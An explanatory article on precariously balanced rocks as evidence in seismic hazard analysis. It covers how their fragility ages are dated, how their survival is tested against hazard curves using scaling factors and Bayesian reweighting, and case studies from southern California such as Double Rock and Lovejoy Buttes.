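Some rocks become precarious when neighbouring blocks fall away, and dating these requires a different sampling plan. At Double Rock, near San Luis Obispo, slabs of chert stand on former sea stacks, pillars of rock that waves carved before the land rose and the sea fell. Blocks a metre or more across have since fallen from the stacks, leaving some of the remaining slabs precarious. Rood and colleagues sampled the surfaces these falls exposed around seven slabs. Each sample dates the fall of a block, and the youngest date around a slab shows when the slab reached its present shape.

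The most fragile of the seven, DRW1, weighs about ten tons. The surfaces around it had ages from 22,000 ± 2,000 to 39,000 ± 4,000 years, so its last missing neighbour fell about 22,000 years ago. The 31 samples from all seven slabs ranged in age from 17,000 to 95,000 years, with a similar spread on both stacks. Rood and colleagues inferred that the slabs shared the same history, and averaged the ages of the six samples in the youngest cluster to get a fragility age of 21,000 ± 2,400 years for the whole site. They later used this age to test a hazard estimate.

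They also checked the assumptions behind the ages. Chert from a notch that waves are cutting today contained about 7% as much beryllium-10 as the old surfaces, and they subtracted that amount. They estimated from the debris below the stacks that erosion had removed at most 2.6 mm every thousand years. Erosion at that rate would make the true ages about 9% older.

Cosmic rays that passed through a slab before it fell would have the opposite effect. A slab of average thickness, 0.68 m, lets through about 7% of them, which Rood and colleagues considered minor. But if such a slab had covered a surface for 60,000 years, the leakage would equal more than 4,000 years of open exposure, a fifth of the site's fragility age. The team thought the missing blocks were probably thicker than the average they had measured, which would have reduced the leakage.

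No dated block fell after about 17,000 years ago. Rood and colleagues thought a lack of strong shaking was the more likely reason, but they could not rule out the drier climate that followed the last ice age as the cause. The fragility age is the same under either explanation.

### Has the rock become precarious only recently?

The main doubt about these ages is that a rock may have been free-standing for a long time but precarious for only the last part of it. The Clyde rock, for example, stands less than 5 km from the Dunstan Fault, which produces an earthquake of about magnitude 7 every 8,000 years on average. Stirling and colleagues expected shaking of less than 0.2 g to topple the rock, which is under half the median that ground-motion models predict there for such an earthquake. Either the shaking had been much weaker than predicted, or the rock had become precarious since the last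 earthquake.

Samples from its side had apparent ages of 45,000 years near the top and 28,000 years just above the ground. The difference could mean that the rock emerged gradually, or it could be due to shielding alone, which the team could not calculate for such an irregular shape. Comparing the top of the rock with its neighbours was more informative. A boulder of silcrete, an extremely hard stone, had an apparent age of 965,000 years, compared with 123,000 for a nearby schist outcrop and 74,000 for the balanced rock, which is also schist. If all three had emerged at about the same time, the schist must have been wearing away at about 5 mm every thousand years.

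At that rate, the rock was about 5 cm larger on every side 10,000 years ago. A slab had also broken off and landed on soil with a radiocarbon age of about 5,400 years, so the rock had changed shape since then. Stirling and colleagues concluded that the rock may have become precarious less than 10,000 years ago and may never have experienced a Dunstan Fault earthquake in its present form.

Adding 5 cm to each side of a rock's base matters most when the base is narrow. A rock whose centre of mass is 1 m up starts to lift at 0.10 g if its base is 20 cm wide, and at 0.15 g with the extra 5 cm on each side. If the base is 60 cm wide, the same addition raises the threshold only from 0.30 g to 0.35 g.

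Later work near Clyde reached a different conclusion. The Southern California Earthquake Center's *Fragile Geologic Features* (2015) describes a study of seven balanced rocks within 2 km of the Clyde Dam, chosen from more than 45. The rocks had been fragile for long enough to have survived several large earthquakes, according to the study's estimates, which were still uncertain.

Seismologists most want to use the most fragile rocks, but there is also the most doubt about how long these rocks have been so fragile. *A simple evolutionary model for fragile geologic features* compares a landscape of balanced rocks to a fruit tree. The rocks gradually "ripen" as they become easier to topple, and each earthquake shakes down the ripest. If the rocks ripen steadily, the most fragile ones still standing may have been that fragile for only a short time.

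Dating can partly resolve this doubt. Old surfaces low on a rock and on its pedestal show that it has been free of soil for a long time, and old scars show that no large neighbour has fallen recently. Slow wear is harder to exclude, because an apparent age of 21,000 years also fits a surface that has always lost 28 mm every thousand years. Geologists need a separate estimate of erosion, such as the one from the debris at Double Rock. Even at the rate estimated there, steady erosion would remove about 5 cm in 21,000 years. However, most of the debris is large blocks, and the sampled surfaces had a heavy coat of varnish, so ordinary wear was probably much slower.

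Geologists cannot date the hidden contact beneath a rock without moving the rock. Rood and colleagues had no information about the contacts under their seven slabs. If a small piece broke off the edge of a rock's base, the rock could become more fragile without changing the age of any surface they sampled.

### How long balanced rocks last

Many studies in southern California assumed a fragility age of 10,000 years for undated rocks. Rood and colleagues concluded from Double Rock that balanced rocks can last twice that long. Their result corrects this assumption more than an earlier measurement, since Bell and colleagues had reported 10,500 years only as a minimum and the Grass Valley rock had already been dated at 18,700 years.

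Other rocks may be even older. Hall, Webb and colleagues (*A case study of a precariously balanced rock*, 2019) cite a tentative estimate that a rock near Roundtop, between the Elsinore and San Jacinto faults, emerged 35,000 years ago. They drilled three cores from it, each about a metre long, and concluded that it had weathered little since it emerged. Pratt, Stirling and colleagues (*Characterizing Precariously Balanced Rocks (PBRs) in the Eastern United States*, 2026) estimate ages of 20,000 to 40,000 years for rocks in the Blue Ridge of Virginia.

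The 1999 Hector Mine earthquake provides a rough check that does not depend on dating the rocks. Brune noted that the section of the fault nearest the rocks that the earthquake toppled had not ruptured for more than 10,000 years before 1999, which fits the ages he had estimated for them.

Some balanced rocks are young, however. The 20 rocks in *Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California* have modelled ages from about 1,000 to about 50,000 years. The default age of 10,000 years would overstate the youngest rock's age about tenfold and understate the oldest's by a factor of about five.

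## How is a rock's survival weighed against a hazard estimate?

Once seismologists have estimated a rock's fragility and fragility age, they can calculate how likely it was to survive if a given hazard estimate is correct. John Anderson and James Brune published the first formal test of this kind in 1999. They gave each rock a single toppling acceleration and a single age, *T*. They took the yearly rate *r* of shaking above that acceleration from the PSHA and calculated the chance of such shaking occurring at least once during the rock's age as 1 − exp(−*rT*). They treated this chance as the confidence with which they could reject the inputs to the PSHA. It reaches 95% when *rT*, the expected number of episodes of such shaking during the rock's age, is 3.

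Anderson and Brune applied the rule at 26 sites in Nevada, using preliminary ages and toppling accelerations. Most of the rocks were inconsistent with two standard hazard models at more than 95% confidence, but the rule could not show which input was at fault. The problem may have been the area sources, zones in which a PSHA lets earthquakes occur away from any known fault. Without them, the hazard estimate was consistent with the rocks at most sites. Excluding only earthquakes below magnitude 6 from the area sources would also reduce the conflict, since their shaking may be too brief to topple some rocks. The ground-motion models may also have overestimated shaking on the lower side of sloping faults, or how much shaking varies at a single site.

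### From fragility to a scaling factor

Baker and colleagues replaced the single toppling acceleration with the full fragility. Their calculation starts with *P*, the probability that the feature fails in any one year:

*P* = sum over all levels of shaking of (yearly rate of that level) × (probability that it destroys the feature)

The yearly rate of each level comes from the slope of the hazard curve. The table shows the sum for an invented rock, with PGV as the measure of shaking and four levels, far fewer than a real calculation uses.

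| PGV | Yearly rate | Chance of toppling the rock | Contribution to *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 cm/s | 0.0020 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |
| 20–40 cm/s | 0.0006 | 0.30 | 0.00018 |
| 40–80 cm/s | 0.00015 | 0.80 | 0.00012 |
| Over 80 cm/s | 0.00003 | 1.00 | 0.00003 |
| Total | | | 0.00037 |

The probability of surviving *T* years is (1 − *P*)^*T*, which is very close to exp(−*PT*) when *P* is small. If the invented rock has been fragile for 10,000 years, *PT* is 3.7 and its chance of surviving is 2.5%.

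Baker and colleagues then ask how far the hazard would have to fall for the rock's survival to be less surprising. They multiply every rate on the hazard curve by a scaling factor α, which multiplies *P* by α as well, and choose α so that the chance of survival is 5%:

α = (1 − 0.05^(1/*T*)) / *P*

For any long period, 1 − 0.05^(1/*T*) is almost exactly ln(20)/*T*, and ln(20) is 3.0. So

α ≈ 3 / (*P* × *T*)

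α is three divided by the number of failures the hazard curve predicts. For the hypothetical rock it is 3/3.7, or 0.81, so the rates would have to fall by about a fifth.

A feature's survival constrains only part of the hazard curve. Baker and colleagues find that part from the contributions in the last column. Shaking below 20 cm/s accounts for 11% of the invented rock's yearly chance of toppling, and shaking below 40 cm/s for 59%, so the median of the motions that would topple it is about 35 cm/s. The median is this low because shaking of 20–40 cm/s, although it topples the rock only 30% of the time, is four times as common as shaking of 40–80 cm/s. Baker and colleagues plot the feature as a point on the scaled hazard curve at this median, and mark the range that accounts for the middle half of the failures. Outside that range, the scaled curve depends on the original curve having the right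 shape.

Hazard curves with the same shape but different heights give the same point, because α offsets the difference. A steeper curve moves the point towards weaker shaking, because strong shaking then causes a smaller share of the failures.

An earlier, rougher method plotted each feature at the PGV with a 95% chance of destroying it and at a yearly rate of 1/*T*. The new point usually lies at weaker shaking and a higher rate. Hazard curves also assign higher rates to weaker shaking, so the two points can lead to much the same conclusion, as they did for the two features that Baker and colleagues compared.

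### Gas cavities in volcanic rock

Baker and colleagues' main example uses lithophysae, thin-walled cavities that gas left in the volcanic rock under Yucca Mountain as it cooled 12.8 million years ago. They formed quickly and have barely changed since, so their fragility age is the age of the rock. The team combined the 1998 hazard curve for the site with a fragility curve based on laboratory tests, and got a *P* of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or one failure every 220,000 years.

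Over 12.8 million years, that makes about 58 expected failures. The probability of none is exp(−58), or about 10⁻²⁵, and α is 3/58, or about 1/19. Hanks and colleagues rounded the age down to 12 million years and got 1/18.

An α of 1/19 divides the rate at which shaking of a given strength occurs by 19. On the relevant part of the Yucca Mountain curve, PGV roughly doubles for each tenfold drop in the rate, so dividing the rates by 19 lowers the PGV expected at a given rate by a factor of about 2.5, not 19.

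The result depends heavily on the fragility curve. Hanks and colleagues also used a second curve, which assumes that the rock responds more linearly to strong shaking. With this curve, the hazard estimate implies about eight expected failures and a 0.03% chance of survival, and they had to divide the rates by only 2.7 to raise that chance to 5%. The cavities' survival contradicts the hazard estimate at the 5% level with either curve, but the two survival probabilities differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

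### Two measures of shaking

A balanced rock is harder to treat than a cavity because its fragility depends on both PGA and PGV, while an ordinary hazard curve covers only one of them. Baker and colleagues filled the gap with recordings made on rock within 20 km of earthquakes. These show how the ratio of PGA to PGV varies with magnitude *M*:

mean of ln(PGA/PGV) = 6.08 − 0.534*M* − 0.074(*M* − 6.07)²

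The standard deviation is 0.49, and the ratio is in units of 1/s. With a PGV of 30 cm/s, the formula gives a typical PGA of about 0.54 g for a magnitude 6 earthquake and 0.30 g for a magnitude 7. At a fixed PGV, the smaller earthquake is therefore more likely to topple the rock. (At a fixed PGA the larger one is, because its pushes last longer.)

The team averaged the rock's fragility over the likely values of the ratio for each magnitude. They then weighted the magnitudes by their contributions to the hazard at each PGV and calculated *P* as before. When they scaled the curve, they assumed that these contributions stayed the same.

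### Fragility that changes with time

Over thousands of years, erosion makes a balanced rock easier to topple, so its yearly chance of failure, *P*(*t*), rises. Its probability of surviving is the product of 1 − *P*(*t*) over every year *t*. This is close to exp(−*N*), where *N* is the sum of the yearly probabilities.

Suppose a rock has been exposed for 70,000 years. For the last 10,000 years its yearly chance of toppling has been 0.0003, but before that it was sturdier and the chance was 0.00002. The expected number of failures is 3 + 1.2 = 4.2, which gives a 1.5% chance of survival. An analyst who applied today's fragility to the full 70,000 years would expect 21 failures and calculate a chance of survival of less than one in a billion.

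Baker and colleagues compared four possible histories for a rock on Yucca Mountain called Matt-cubed. They measured its fragility by the peak ground velocity (PGV) that has a 50% chance of toppling it, now about 20 cm/s. In two of the histories, this value starts at 500 cm/s, when the cliff face was first exposed 200,000 years ago. They chose 500 cm/s because underground nuclear tests had shattered cliffs elsewhere in Nevada with shaking of about that strength. The value then falls along either a straight or a curved path on a logarithmic scale, and levels off 15,000 years ago, when a warmer, drier climate slowed erosion. In the other two histories, the rock is immovable until it suddenly takes its present form, either 70,000 years ago (its approximate cosmic-ray age) or 15,000 years ago (the minimum age from its varnish).

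The straight and curved paths gave nearly the same constraint. In both, the median failure-causing PGV was higher than in the sudden histories, because the rock was sturdier for most of its existence and only stronger shaking would have toppled it. The 15,000-year history gave the weakest constraint. Since α is about 3/(*P* × *T*), reducing the age from 70,000 to 15,000 years raises α by a factor of 4.7. Hanks and colleagues list an α of about 1/30 for this rock at 70,000 years, so at 15,000 years it would be about 1/6.

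Baker and colleagues concluded that the constraint was relatively insensitive to the choice of fragility history, though they wanted more experience before generalising. But in all four histories they tested, the rock has been about as fragile as it is now for at least 15,000 years. They did not test a history in which it became precarious only in the last few thousand years, and that possibility is the main doubt about balanced rocks elsewhere.

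### What the 5% means

The 5% threshold is a convention from statistical hypothesis testing. Baker and colleagues call it somewhat arbitrary and say that 1% or 10% would also do. For the cavities, a 1% threshold would give an α of about 1/12 and a 10% threshold about 1/25.

The scaled curve is the highest hazard curve the test allows, so it is a poor estimate of the true hazard. If it were correct, the feature would have had only a one in twenty chance of surviving. Any lower curve would make survival more likely, and the test gives no basis for choosing among them.

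The 5% threshold does not mean that 5% of an original population of rocks is still standing. It also does not mean that a rejected hazard curve has a 5% chance of being right, because that chance depends partly on how credible the curve was before anyone looked at the rock and on how well the alternatives explain the rock's survival.

### Several rocks at one site

The 5% applies to a single feature. Baker and colleagues note that about 100 fragile features have been found at Yucca Mountain, and that all of them surviving is less probable than any one surviving. They did not calculate the joint probability because of the practical difficulties.

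Neighbouring rocks are shaken by the same earthquakes, so an analyst can't simply multiply their survival probabilities. If a second rock identical to the one in the first table stood beside it, multiplying would give 2.5% × 2.5%, or 0.06%. The correct calculation finds the chance that each level of shaking topples at least one of the rocks. If their responses to the same shaking are independent, that chance is 51% for shaking of 20–40 cm/s, where each rock alone has a 30% chance of falling. Repeating this for every level gives 5.6 expected episodes in 10,000 years that topple at least one rock, and a joint survival probability of 0.4%. If both rocks always fell in exactly the same shaking, the joint probability would stay at 2.5%.

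Rood and colleagues had seven slabs at Double Rock but tested the hazard estimates against only the most fragile, DRW1. They considered rejecting only the estimates that conflicted with both DRW1 and the next most fragile slab, but the sturdier slab would then have set the limit. They were equally confident in their assessments of both slabs, so they saw no reason to accept this weaker constraint.

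### Rejecting or reweighting the models

The scaling factor shows how far the mean hazard curve is from agreeing with a feature, but analysts have to return to the logic tree to get a new hazard estimate. Rood and colleagues drew 20,000 equally weighted hazard curves from theirs and tested each one separately. If a curve gave DRW1 less than a 5% chance of surviving, they set its weight to zero. They then rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one and calculated a new mean. Rood et al. applied the same kind of test to a single component, a ground-motion model.

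Testing the curves one at a time can give a very different answer from testing their mean. The logic tree in the earlier example gives a weight of 0.6 to a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year and 0.4 to a rate of 1 in 5,000. If these are the rates of shaking that topples a certain rock, the mean rate of 0.00068 per year gives the rock a 0.1% chance of surviving 10,000 years. The two branches give 0.005% and 13.5%, with a weighted average of 5.4%. The rock's survival is strong evidence against the first branch and hardly any against the second. Testing only the mean curve would hide this difference, because the first branch supplies most of the mean.

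Bayesian updating does without the cutoff. It multiplies the weight of each branch by the probability of survival under that branch, and then rescales the weights to add up to one:

new weight = (old weight × survival probability) / (sum of the same product over all branches)

If the rock has been fragile for 2,900 years, its chance of surviving is 5.5% under the first branch and 56% under the second. Multiplying these by the branches' original weights gives 0.6 × 0.055 = 0.033 and 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.224. The first branch's new weight is therefore 0.033/(0.033 + 0.224), or 13%, and the mean rate of toppling shaking falls from about 1 in 1,500 per year to about 1 in 3,300. The next table compares the two methods for different fragility ages.

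| Fragility age | Survival under first branch | Survival under second branch | Return period after rejection at 5% | Return period after Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 37% | 82% | 1,500 years | 1,900 years |
| 2,900 years | 5.5% | 56% | 1,500 years | 3,300 years |
| 3,100 years | 4.5% | 54% | 5,000 years | 3,500 years |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 13.5% | 5,000 years | 5,000 years |

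The rejection rule gives the rock no weight until its age passes 3,000 years and then discards the first branch. A 200-year difference in age therefore more than triples the return period, and few geologists can date a rock that precisely. Bayesian updating changes the estimate gradually, and the two methods agree when the evidence is strong.

Bayesian updating relies more heavily on the logic tree, however, because it treats the original weights as probabilities and assumes that one of the branches is close to the truth. If the rock were 20,000 years old, its chance of surviving would be 1.8% even under the second branch. The rejection rule would discard both branches, and the analysts would know they needed a new model. Bayesian updating would give the second branch almost all the weight, because it only compares the branches with each other. An analyst can catch the problem by also checking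 the average survival probability under the original weights, which is 0.7% here.

Rood and colleagues saw the appeal of having no cutoff but left Bayesian updating to later work, partly because it interferes with the way analysts build logic trees. Suppose a tree has two choices, a high or low slip rate for the fault and a strong or weak ground-motion model, and all four combinations start with equal weight. The combinations predict the following numbers of toppling episodes during a rock's lifetime:

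| Slip rate | Ground-motion model | Expected topplings | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 8 | 25% | 0.04% |
| High | Weak | 2 | 25% | 15% |
| Low | Strong | 2 | 25% | 15% |
| Low | Weak | 0.5 | 25% | 69% |

The strong ground-motion model started with half the weight whether the slip rate was low or high. After the update, it has 18% of the weight among branches with a low slip rate but only 0.2% among those with a high one. This is correct as probability, since the rock is least likely to have survived if the strong model and the high slip rate are both right. But separate teams of experts usually set the weights for slip rates and ground motion, largely independently, and neither team can now give the strong model a single weight. Rejecting whole branches creates the same problem. Rood and colleagues recommended that experts inspect the branches that lose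 most of their weight and decide whether to revise the models behind them.

*San Andreas fault earthquake hazard model validation using probabilistic analysis* (Rood, Stafford and Rood, 2024) used Bayesian updating to reweight a hazard model by the joint survival probability of five balanced rocks at Lovejoy Buttes, in the Mojave Desert.

### Are the years independent?

All these calculations treat each year as an independent chance of failure. Earthquakes that cluster in time would break this assumption. If a site is expected to have had five earthquakes strong enough to topple a rock, and they occur independently, the chance that it had none is 0.7%. If they always come in groups of five, the first in a group topples the rock and the later ones add no further risk. Only one group is then expected, so the chance of having had none rises to 37%.

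Anderson and Brune, in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question the ergodic assumption. An ordinary PSHA makes this assumption when it treats the scatter in shaking among recording stations as the scatter that one site would see from one earthquake to the next. But some of the differences among stations come from the rock under each station and along the path from the fault, and those differences stay the same every time the fault ruptures.

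Anderson and Brune consider a site 15 km from a fault that produces only magnitude 8 earthquakes. The ground-motion model gives a median PGA of 0.36 g, with a standard deviation of 0.43 in natural logarithms. A rock there that topples at 0.5 g has a 22% chance of falling in the first earthquake. If the shaking varies independently from one earthquake to the next, the rock's chance of surviving 20 earthquakes is 0.78²⁰, or 0.7%. If every earthquake shakes the site the same way, the rock is as likely to survive all 20 as it is to survive the first, which is a 78% chance.

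Reality lies somewhere between these extremes. The total variance is the sum of a part that changes between earthquakes and a part that repeats at the site:

σ_total² = σ_random² + σ_repeatable²

Anderson and Brune proposed that σ_random is less than 0.15 for large earthquakes, about a third of the total in their example, but said experiments were needed to settle the matter. If they are right, an ordinary PSHA overstates the hazard at sites that have been through many earthquakes. A standing rock may then contradict the ergodic assumption without contradicting the median of the ground-motion model.

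A logic tree can represent the repeatable part as epistemic uncertainty, with separate branches for sites that shake more or less than average. Rood and colleagues used such a ground-motion model at Double Rock because they thought it made no sense to test an ergodic hazard curve against evidence from one site. The rock's survival then helps show which branch describes the site. The years need to be independent only within each branch, so analysts should calculate survival over the full period for each branch before averaging the results, as in the two-branch example.

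### Doubt about the rock itself

Both methods also depend on the rock's age and fragility. Rood and colleagues repeated their test with nine combinations of low, middle and high values for DRW1's age and fragility. An analyst can also account for uncertainty in these values by averaging the survival probability over the possible ages or fragilities.

A small doubt about a feature's age or strength can greatly weaken the evidence it provides. In the two-branch example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the rock has been precarious for 10,000 years and a 10% chance that it has been precarious for only 1,000. The rock's average survival probability under the first branch rises from 0.005% to 3.7%, almost entirely because of the younger age. Bayesian updating then leaves that branch with 21% of the weight, compared with 0.05% if the age were certain, and the mean return period is about 2,700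 years instead of 5,000. The same reasoning applies to the gas cavities. If there is one chance in a thousand that they are much stronger than the fragility curve implies, their survival probability is up to about one in a thousand, and 10⁻²⁵ no longer measures the strength of the evidence.

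## What do the rocks show in southern California?

Large earthquakes strike southern California every century or two, so a rock that has stood there for 10,000 years should have been through dozens of them. In his 1996 survey of the region, Brune documented four zones of precarious rocks, including one near Victorville, 30 km from the San Andreas fault, and seven zones of somewhat sturdier rocks. Anderson and Brune later wrote that the rocks' distribution was inconsistent with the strong shaking on the region's newest probabilistic hazard maps. The 1996 US Geological Survey maps gave a peak ground acceleration of 1.2 to 1.6 g close to the faults for a return period of 2,475 years.

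The conflict was sharper closer to the San Andreas fault. At Lovejoy Buttes, 15 km from the fault in the Mojave Desert, Brune found a rock that he estimated could topple at an acceleration of a little over 0.4 g. Ground-motion models of the 1990s predicted about that much shaking there, on average, for a magnitude 8 earthquake, so each such earthquake should have had roughly an even chance of toppling the rock.

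The American Scientist article calculates the odds of survival for similar rocks near Palmdale, 18 km from the fault. If a great earthquake happens every 200 years, a 10,000-year-old rock has been through 50. If the rock had a 50% chance of falling in each earthquake, its odds of surviving them all would be about 1 in 10¹⁵. With a 10% chance in each, it would survive 0.5% of the time. The rock is more likely than not to be standing today only if its chance of falling is about 1% or less per earthquake. This calculation assumes that the 50 earthquakes are independent, an assumption that became one of the main points in dispute.

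### Is the ground unusually quiet?

*Assessment of the Site Conditions of Precariously Balanced Rocks* (Stirling, Anooshehpoor and colleagues, 2002) concluded that site conditions, such as ground that shakes less than ground elsewhere, did not explain why the rocks were standing where the maps predicted a high PGA. The study compared peak velocities from 56 small earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 to 4.8, in five frequency bands, at two precarious-rock sites in the Mojave and three permanent stations on ordinary engineering rock. Above about four cycles a second, the precarious-rock sites shook slightly harder than the stations, by up to 25% to 50%, and PGA comes mainly from these high frequencies.

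Below four cycles a second, however, the precarious-rock sites shook considerably less than the stations. Large rocks need long pushes to topple. At four cycles a second, the ground pushes in one direction for only about an eighth of a second, and a push that short must exceed 1 g to topple the 2 m block in the earlier example. Weak shaking at low frequencies may therefore have helped the larger rocks survive, even though the measurements rule out quiet ground as an explanation for the conflict over PGA.

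Glenn Biasi, a seismologist who worked with Brune, told High Country News that a couple of dozen rocks within 10 miles of the San Andreas would topple at about 0.35 g, but had survived some 50 earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8. He inferred that hard bedrock keeps the shaking below that level even in the largest earthquakes. If he is right, a magnitude 8 earthquake would shake a wider area than a magnitude 7, but no harder. However, the rocks' survival does not establish 0.35 g as a physical limit, and there are few recordings from hard rock close to large earthquakes to test the idea.

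### Between the Elsinore and San Jacinto faults

South-east of Riverside, the Elsinore and San Jacinto fault zones run roughly parallel, about 35 km apart, with a band of balanced rocks midway between them. Science News' *Shaken but Not Stirred* reports at least 60 rock formations in a strip 120 km long and 5 km wide, all at least 14 km from the nearest fault. In *Band of Precariously Balanced Rocks Between the Elsinore and San Jacinto*, Brune, Anooshehpoor and Purvance (2006) interpreted this pattern as a sign that many large earthquakes on the two faults had toppled the rocks closer to them, but that the shaking midway between the faults had been weak enough to leave the others standing.

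The precarious rocks start to rock at an estimated 0.32 ± 0.10 g, based on field tests and photographs. The long pulses of the 1999 Izmit earthquake in Turkey and the 2002 Denali earthquake in Alaska would topple them at accelerations within the same range. These accelerations are roughly the median that ground-motion models predicted at the rocks' sites for a magnitude 7 earthquake. They are somewhat below the level one standard deviation above the median, and far below the hazard maps' value for a return period of 2,475 years.

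According to Science News, hazard estimates implied that shaking strong enough to topple the rocks occurred about once in 2,500 years. A rock that had been precarious for 10,000 years would then have experienced such shaking four times on average and had a 1.8% chance of surviving. A single rock is only modest evidence against the estimates. If it had become precarious only 7,000 years ago, its chance of surviving would be 6%, above the usual 5% threshold for rejecting them. The evidence is stronger because the same pattern holds along the whole band.

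The rocks constrain the shaking at their sites. Science News went further than this evidence when it reported that earthquakes on the nearby faults had not exceeded magnitude 7 in recent millennia. The rocks would also have stayed standing through a larger earthquake that shook their sites less than expected.

Some of the predicted shaking came from earthquakes on faults that may not exist. As in Nevada, the hazard models included "background" earthquakes away from any known fault. Brune, Biasi and colleagues (2010), in *Assumed Background Seismicity as a Partial Explanation*, found that the 2008 California model placed earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 to 7 within 20 km of balanced rocks, and often within 5 km. At some sites these earthquakes accounted for at least half of the hazard, even where the bedrock was well exposed and geologists had mapped no nearby fault that could produce them. If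 they accounted for half the hazard in the band between the Elsinore and San Jacinto faults, removing them would raise the chance of a 10,000-year-old rock surviving from 1.8% to 13.5%.

Removing background earthquakes from the model everywhere would be a mistake, though. Mark Petersen of the USGS pointed out in 2006 that they were included because earthquakes can strike on unknown faults, as one did at Northridge in 1994. He accepted that the balanced rocks suggested there were no such faults near the San Jacinto and Elsinore zones. Farther west, between the Elsinore and Newport–Inglewood faults, Brune found no precarious rocks where he would have expected them. He suggested that earthquakes on buried faults might have toppled any that once stood there.

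### The rocks beside two faults

In the San Bernardino Mountains, where the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults approach each other, dozens of balanced boulders stand within 10 km of both. They are an exception to Brune's earlier finding that precarious rocks are missing near large earthquakes. *Balanced boulders in earthquake country highlight interconnected faults* (Morton, 2015) describes a study of 36 of them, some as big as a house. Most had been exposed for 10,000 to 18,000 years, long enough for about 100 large earthquakes. The researchers combined tilt tests in the field with physical models on shake tables and concluded that one or more of the region's past earthquakes should have toppled all 36.

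Grant Ludwig, Brune and colleagues argued in *Reconciling precariously balanced rocks with large earthquakes on the San Andreas fault* (2015) that the rocks could have survived only if the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults behave as one system. An earthquake might rupture part of the San Andreas and then jump to the San Jacinto instead of running straight past the rocks. The path matters because a rupture travels at nearly the speed of the waves it produces, so waves from successive parts of the fault arrive almost together at a site ahead of it. There they form a strong, long pulse of the kind that topples rocks. Sites behind the rupture, or near where it stops, tend to receive weaker and more drawn-out shaking.

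A break in the San Jacinto fault may have a similar effect. *Broadband Ground Motions from Dynamic Models of Rupture* (Olsen, Brune and colleagues, 2015) describes a 25 km step-over where the fault's two northernmost strands run side by side, about 4 km apart. Brune had found surprisingly fragile rocks nearby and concluded that a step-over can stop one segment's waves from building up strongly along the next.

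The rocks cannot show which of these rupture patterns occurred. Grant Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that balanced rocks, fault trenches and historical damage reports can together identify the more likely rupture histories, but cannot narrow them to one. John Anderson, who was not involved in the study but had worked with Brune on the earlier Nevada tests, told Morton that a mismatch between a rock and the national hazard map was no reason to discard the whole map. He thought the boulders were a clue that something unusual happens in that area, and he wanted more instruments there to test the idea.

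### Twenty rocks against newer models

Part of the early conflict came from old ground-motion models. The large earthquakes in Turkey, Taiwan and Alaska between 1999 and 2002 shook nearby ground less than those models predicted. By 2007 seismologists were developing replacements, and Brune's group wrote in American Scientist that it expected the new models to agree better with the rocks.

Rood et al. tested a later generation of these models, NGA-West2, with 20 dated rocks in southern California. NGA-West2 contains five models, which different teams fitted to a shared worldwide set of recordings. Rood et al. took the earthquakes from the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3), which gives a yearly rate for each of many possible ruptures, including ones that spread from fault to fault.

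Dating the rocks with beryllium-10 took a lot of work. SCEC's *Evolution of precariously balanced rocks (PBRs) in the Mojave desert* describes one earlier stage, in which the team measured 58 samples from seven rocks.

None of the ground-motion models was consistent with the survival of all 20 rocks. Rood et al. removed the model that conflicted with the most rocks, I14, which the engineer I. M. Idriss published in 2014. For a return period of 2,475 years, removing I14 lowered the mean estimate of shaking by 2% to 7%. It also narrowed the 5th–95th fractile range, which holds the middle 90% of the logic tree's weight, by 10% to 36%.

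The drop in the mean is small because four of the five models remained. If four equally weighted models each predict 1.0 g and a fifth predicts 1.2 g, their average is 1.04 g, and removing the fifth lowers it by only 4%. The 2% to 7% drop therefore measures the effect of removing one model. The rocks' full disagreement with the hazard estimate could be much larger, since every model conflicted with at least one rock.

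However, consistency with all 20 rocks is a strict standard. California has thousands of balanced rocks, and even a correct model would give some that are still standing a low chance of survival. The case against I14 is stronger than against the others because I14 failed for more rocks.

### Five rocks at Lovejoy Buttes

For their 2024 study, Rood and colleagues returned to Lovejoy Buttes and used five rocks there to test a hazard model. According to Nature World News (2023), the model consisted of UCERF3 and SWUS, a set of ground-motion models developed for nuclear plants in the south-western United States. The researchers described each rock's fragility using both PGA and PGV/PGA, and allowed for uncertainty in its age and fragility when they reweighted the branches of the logic tree.

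For a return period of 10,000 years, the update lowered the mean estimate of shaking by 65% and narrowed the 5th–95th fractile range by 72%. Rood and colleagues concluded that both the earthquake model and the ground-motion models for the southern San Andreas needed re-evaluation. The narrower range means that the surviving weight is concentrated on a few similar branches, which may all share an error.

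News articles often misreported the 65% reduction as a forecast for a particular earthquake. Cano Bordajandi wrote in *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA*, an Imperial College London article, that the ground would shake 65% less in a once-in-10,000-years earthquake. Live Science's *Balanced boulders on San Andreas fault* applied the figure to the "Big One", the next great earthquake on the fault. But great earthquakes on the San Andreas happen far more often than once in 10,000 years. The figure applies to a level of shaking that the site should exceed only once in that time, when one of many large earthquakes shakes it unusually hard. An estimate of that level can drop a lot while the expected shaking in a typical large earthquake stays the same.

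The result also applies to hard rock in the Mojave. Much of Los Angeles stands on soft sediment, which the American Scientist article compares to a bowl of jelly. The same earthquake can shake soft sediment much harder than hard rock.

Petersen, who leads the USGS national hazard model, told Science that the Lovejoy Buttes results were "good data", but he thought it was too early to include them in the next map update. The lead researcher, Anna Rood, wanted practitioners to adopt the method. She also said that such a large inconsistency raised questions about how well seismologists understand earthquakes.

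### Why one reduction was 65% and the other under 7%

The two reductions differ even more when expressed as rates. On the hazard curve for Baker's two-fault site, lowering the 2,475-year shaking by 5% cuts the yearly rate of exceedance by less than a fifth. Lowering the 10,000-year shaking by 65% takes it from about 1.7 g to 0.6 g. The original curve had the site exceeding 0.6 g about once in 320 years, and the reduction changes that to once in 10,000 years, which lowers the rate by a factor of about 30.

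Much of the difference comes from what the researchers allowed to change. Rood et al. kept the earthquake model and four of the five ground-motion models, so their estimate could fall only as far as those four allowed. In the other study, Rood and colleagues changed the weights of all the branches, including the alternatives for the earthquakes, so they could move nearly all the weight to the branches with the weakest shaking. Five rocks at one site also together test the hazard there more strongly than one rock does.

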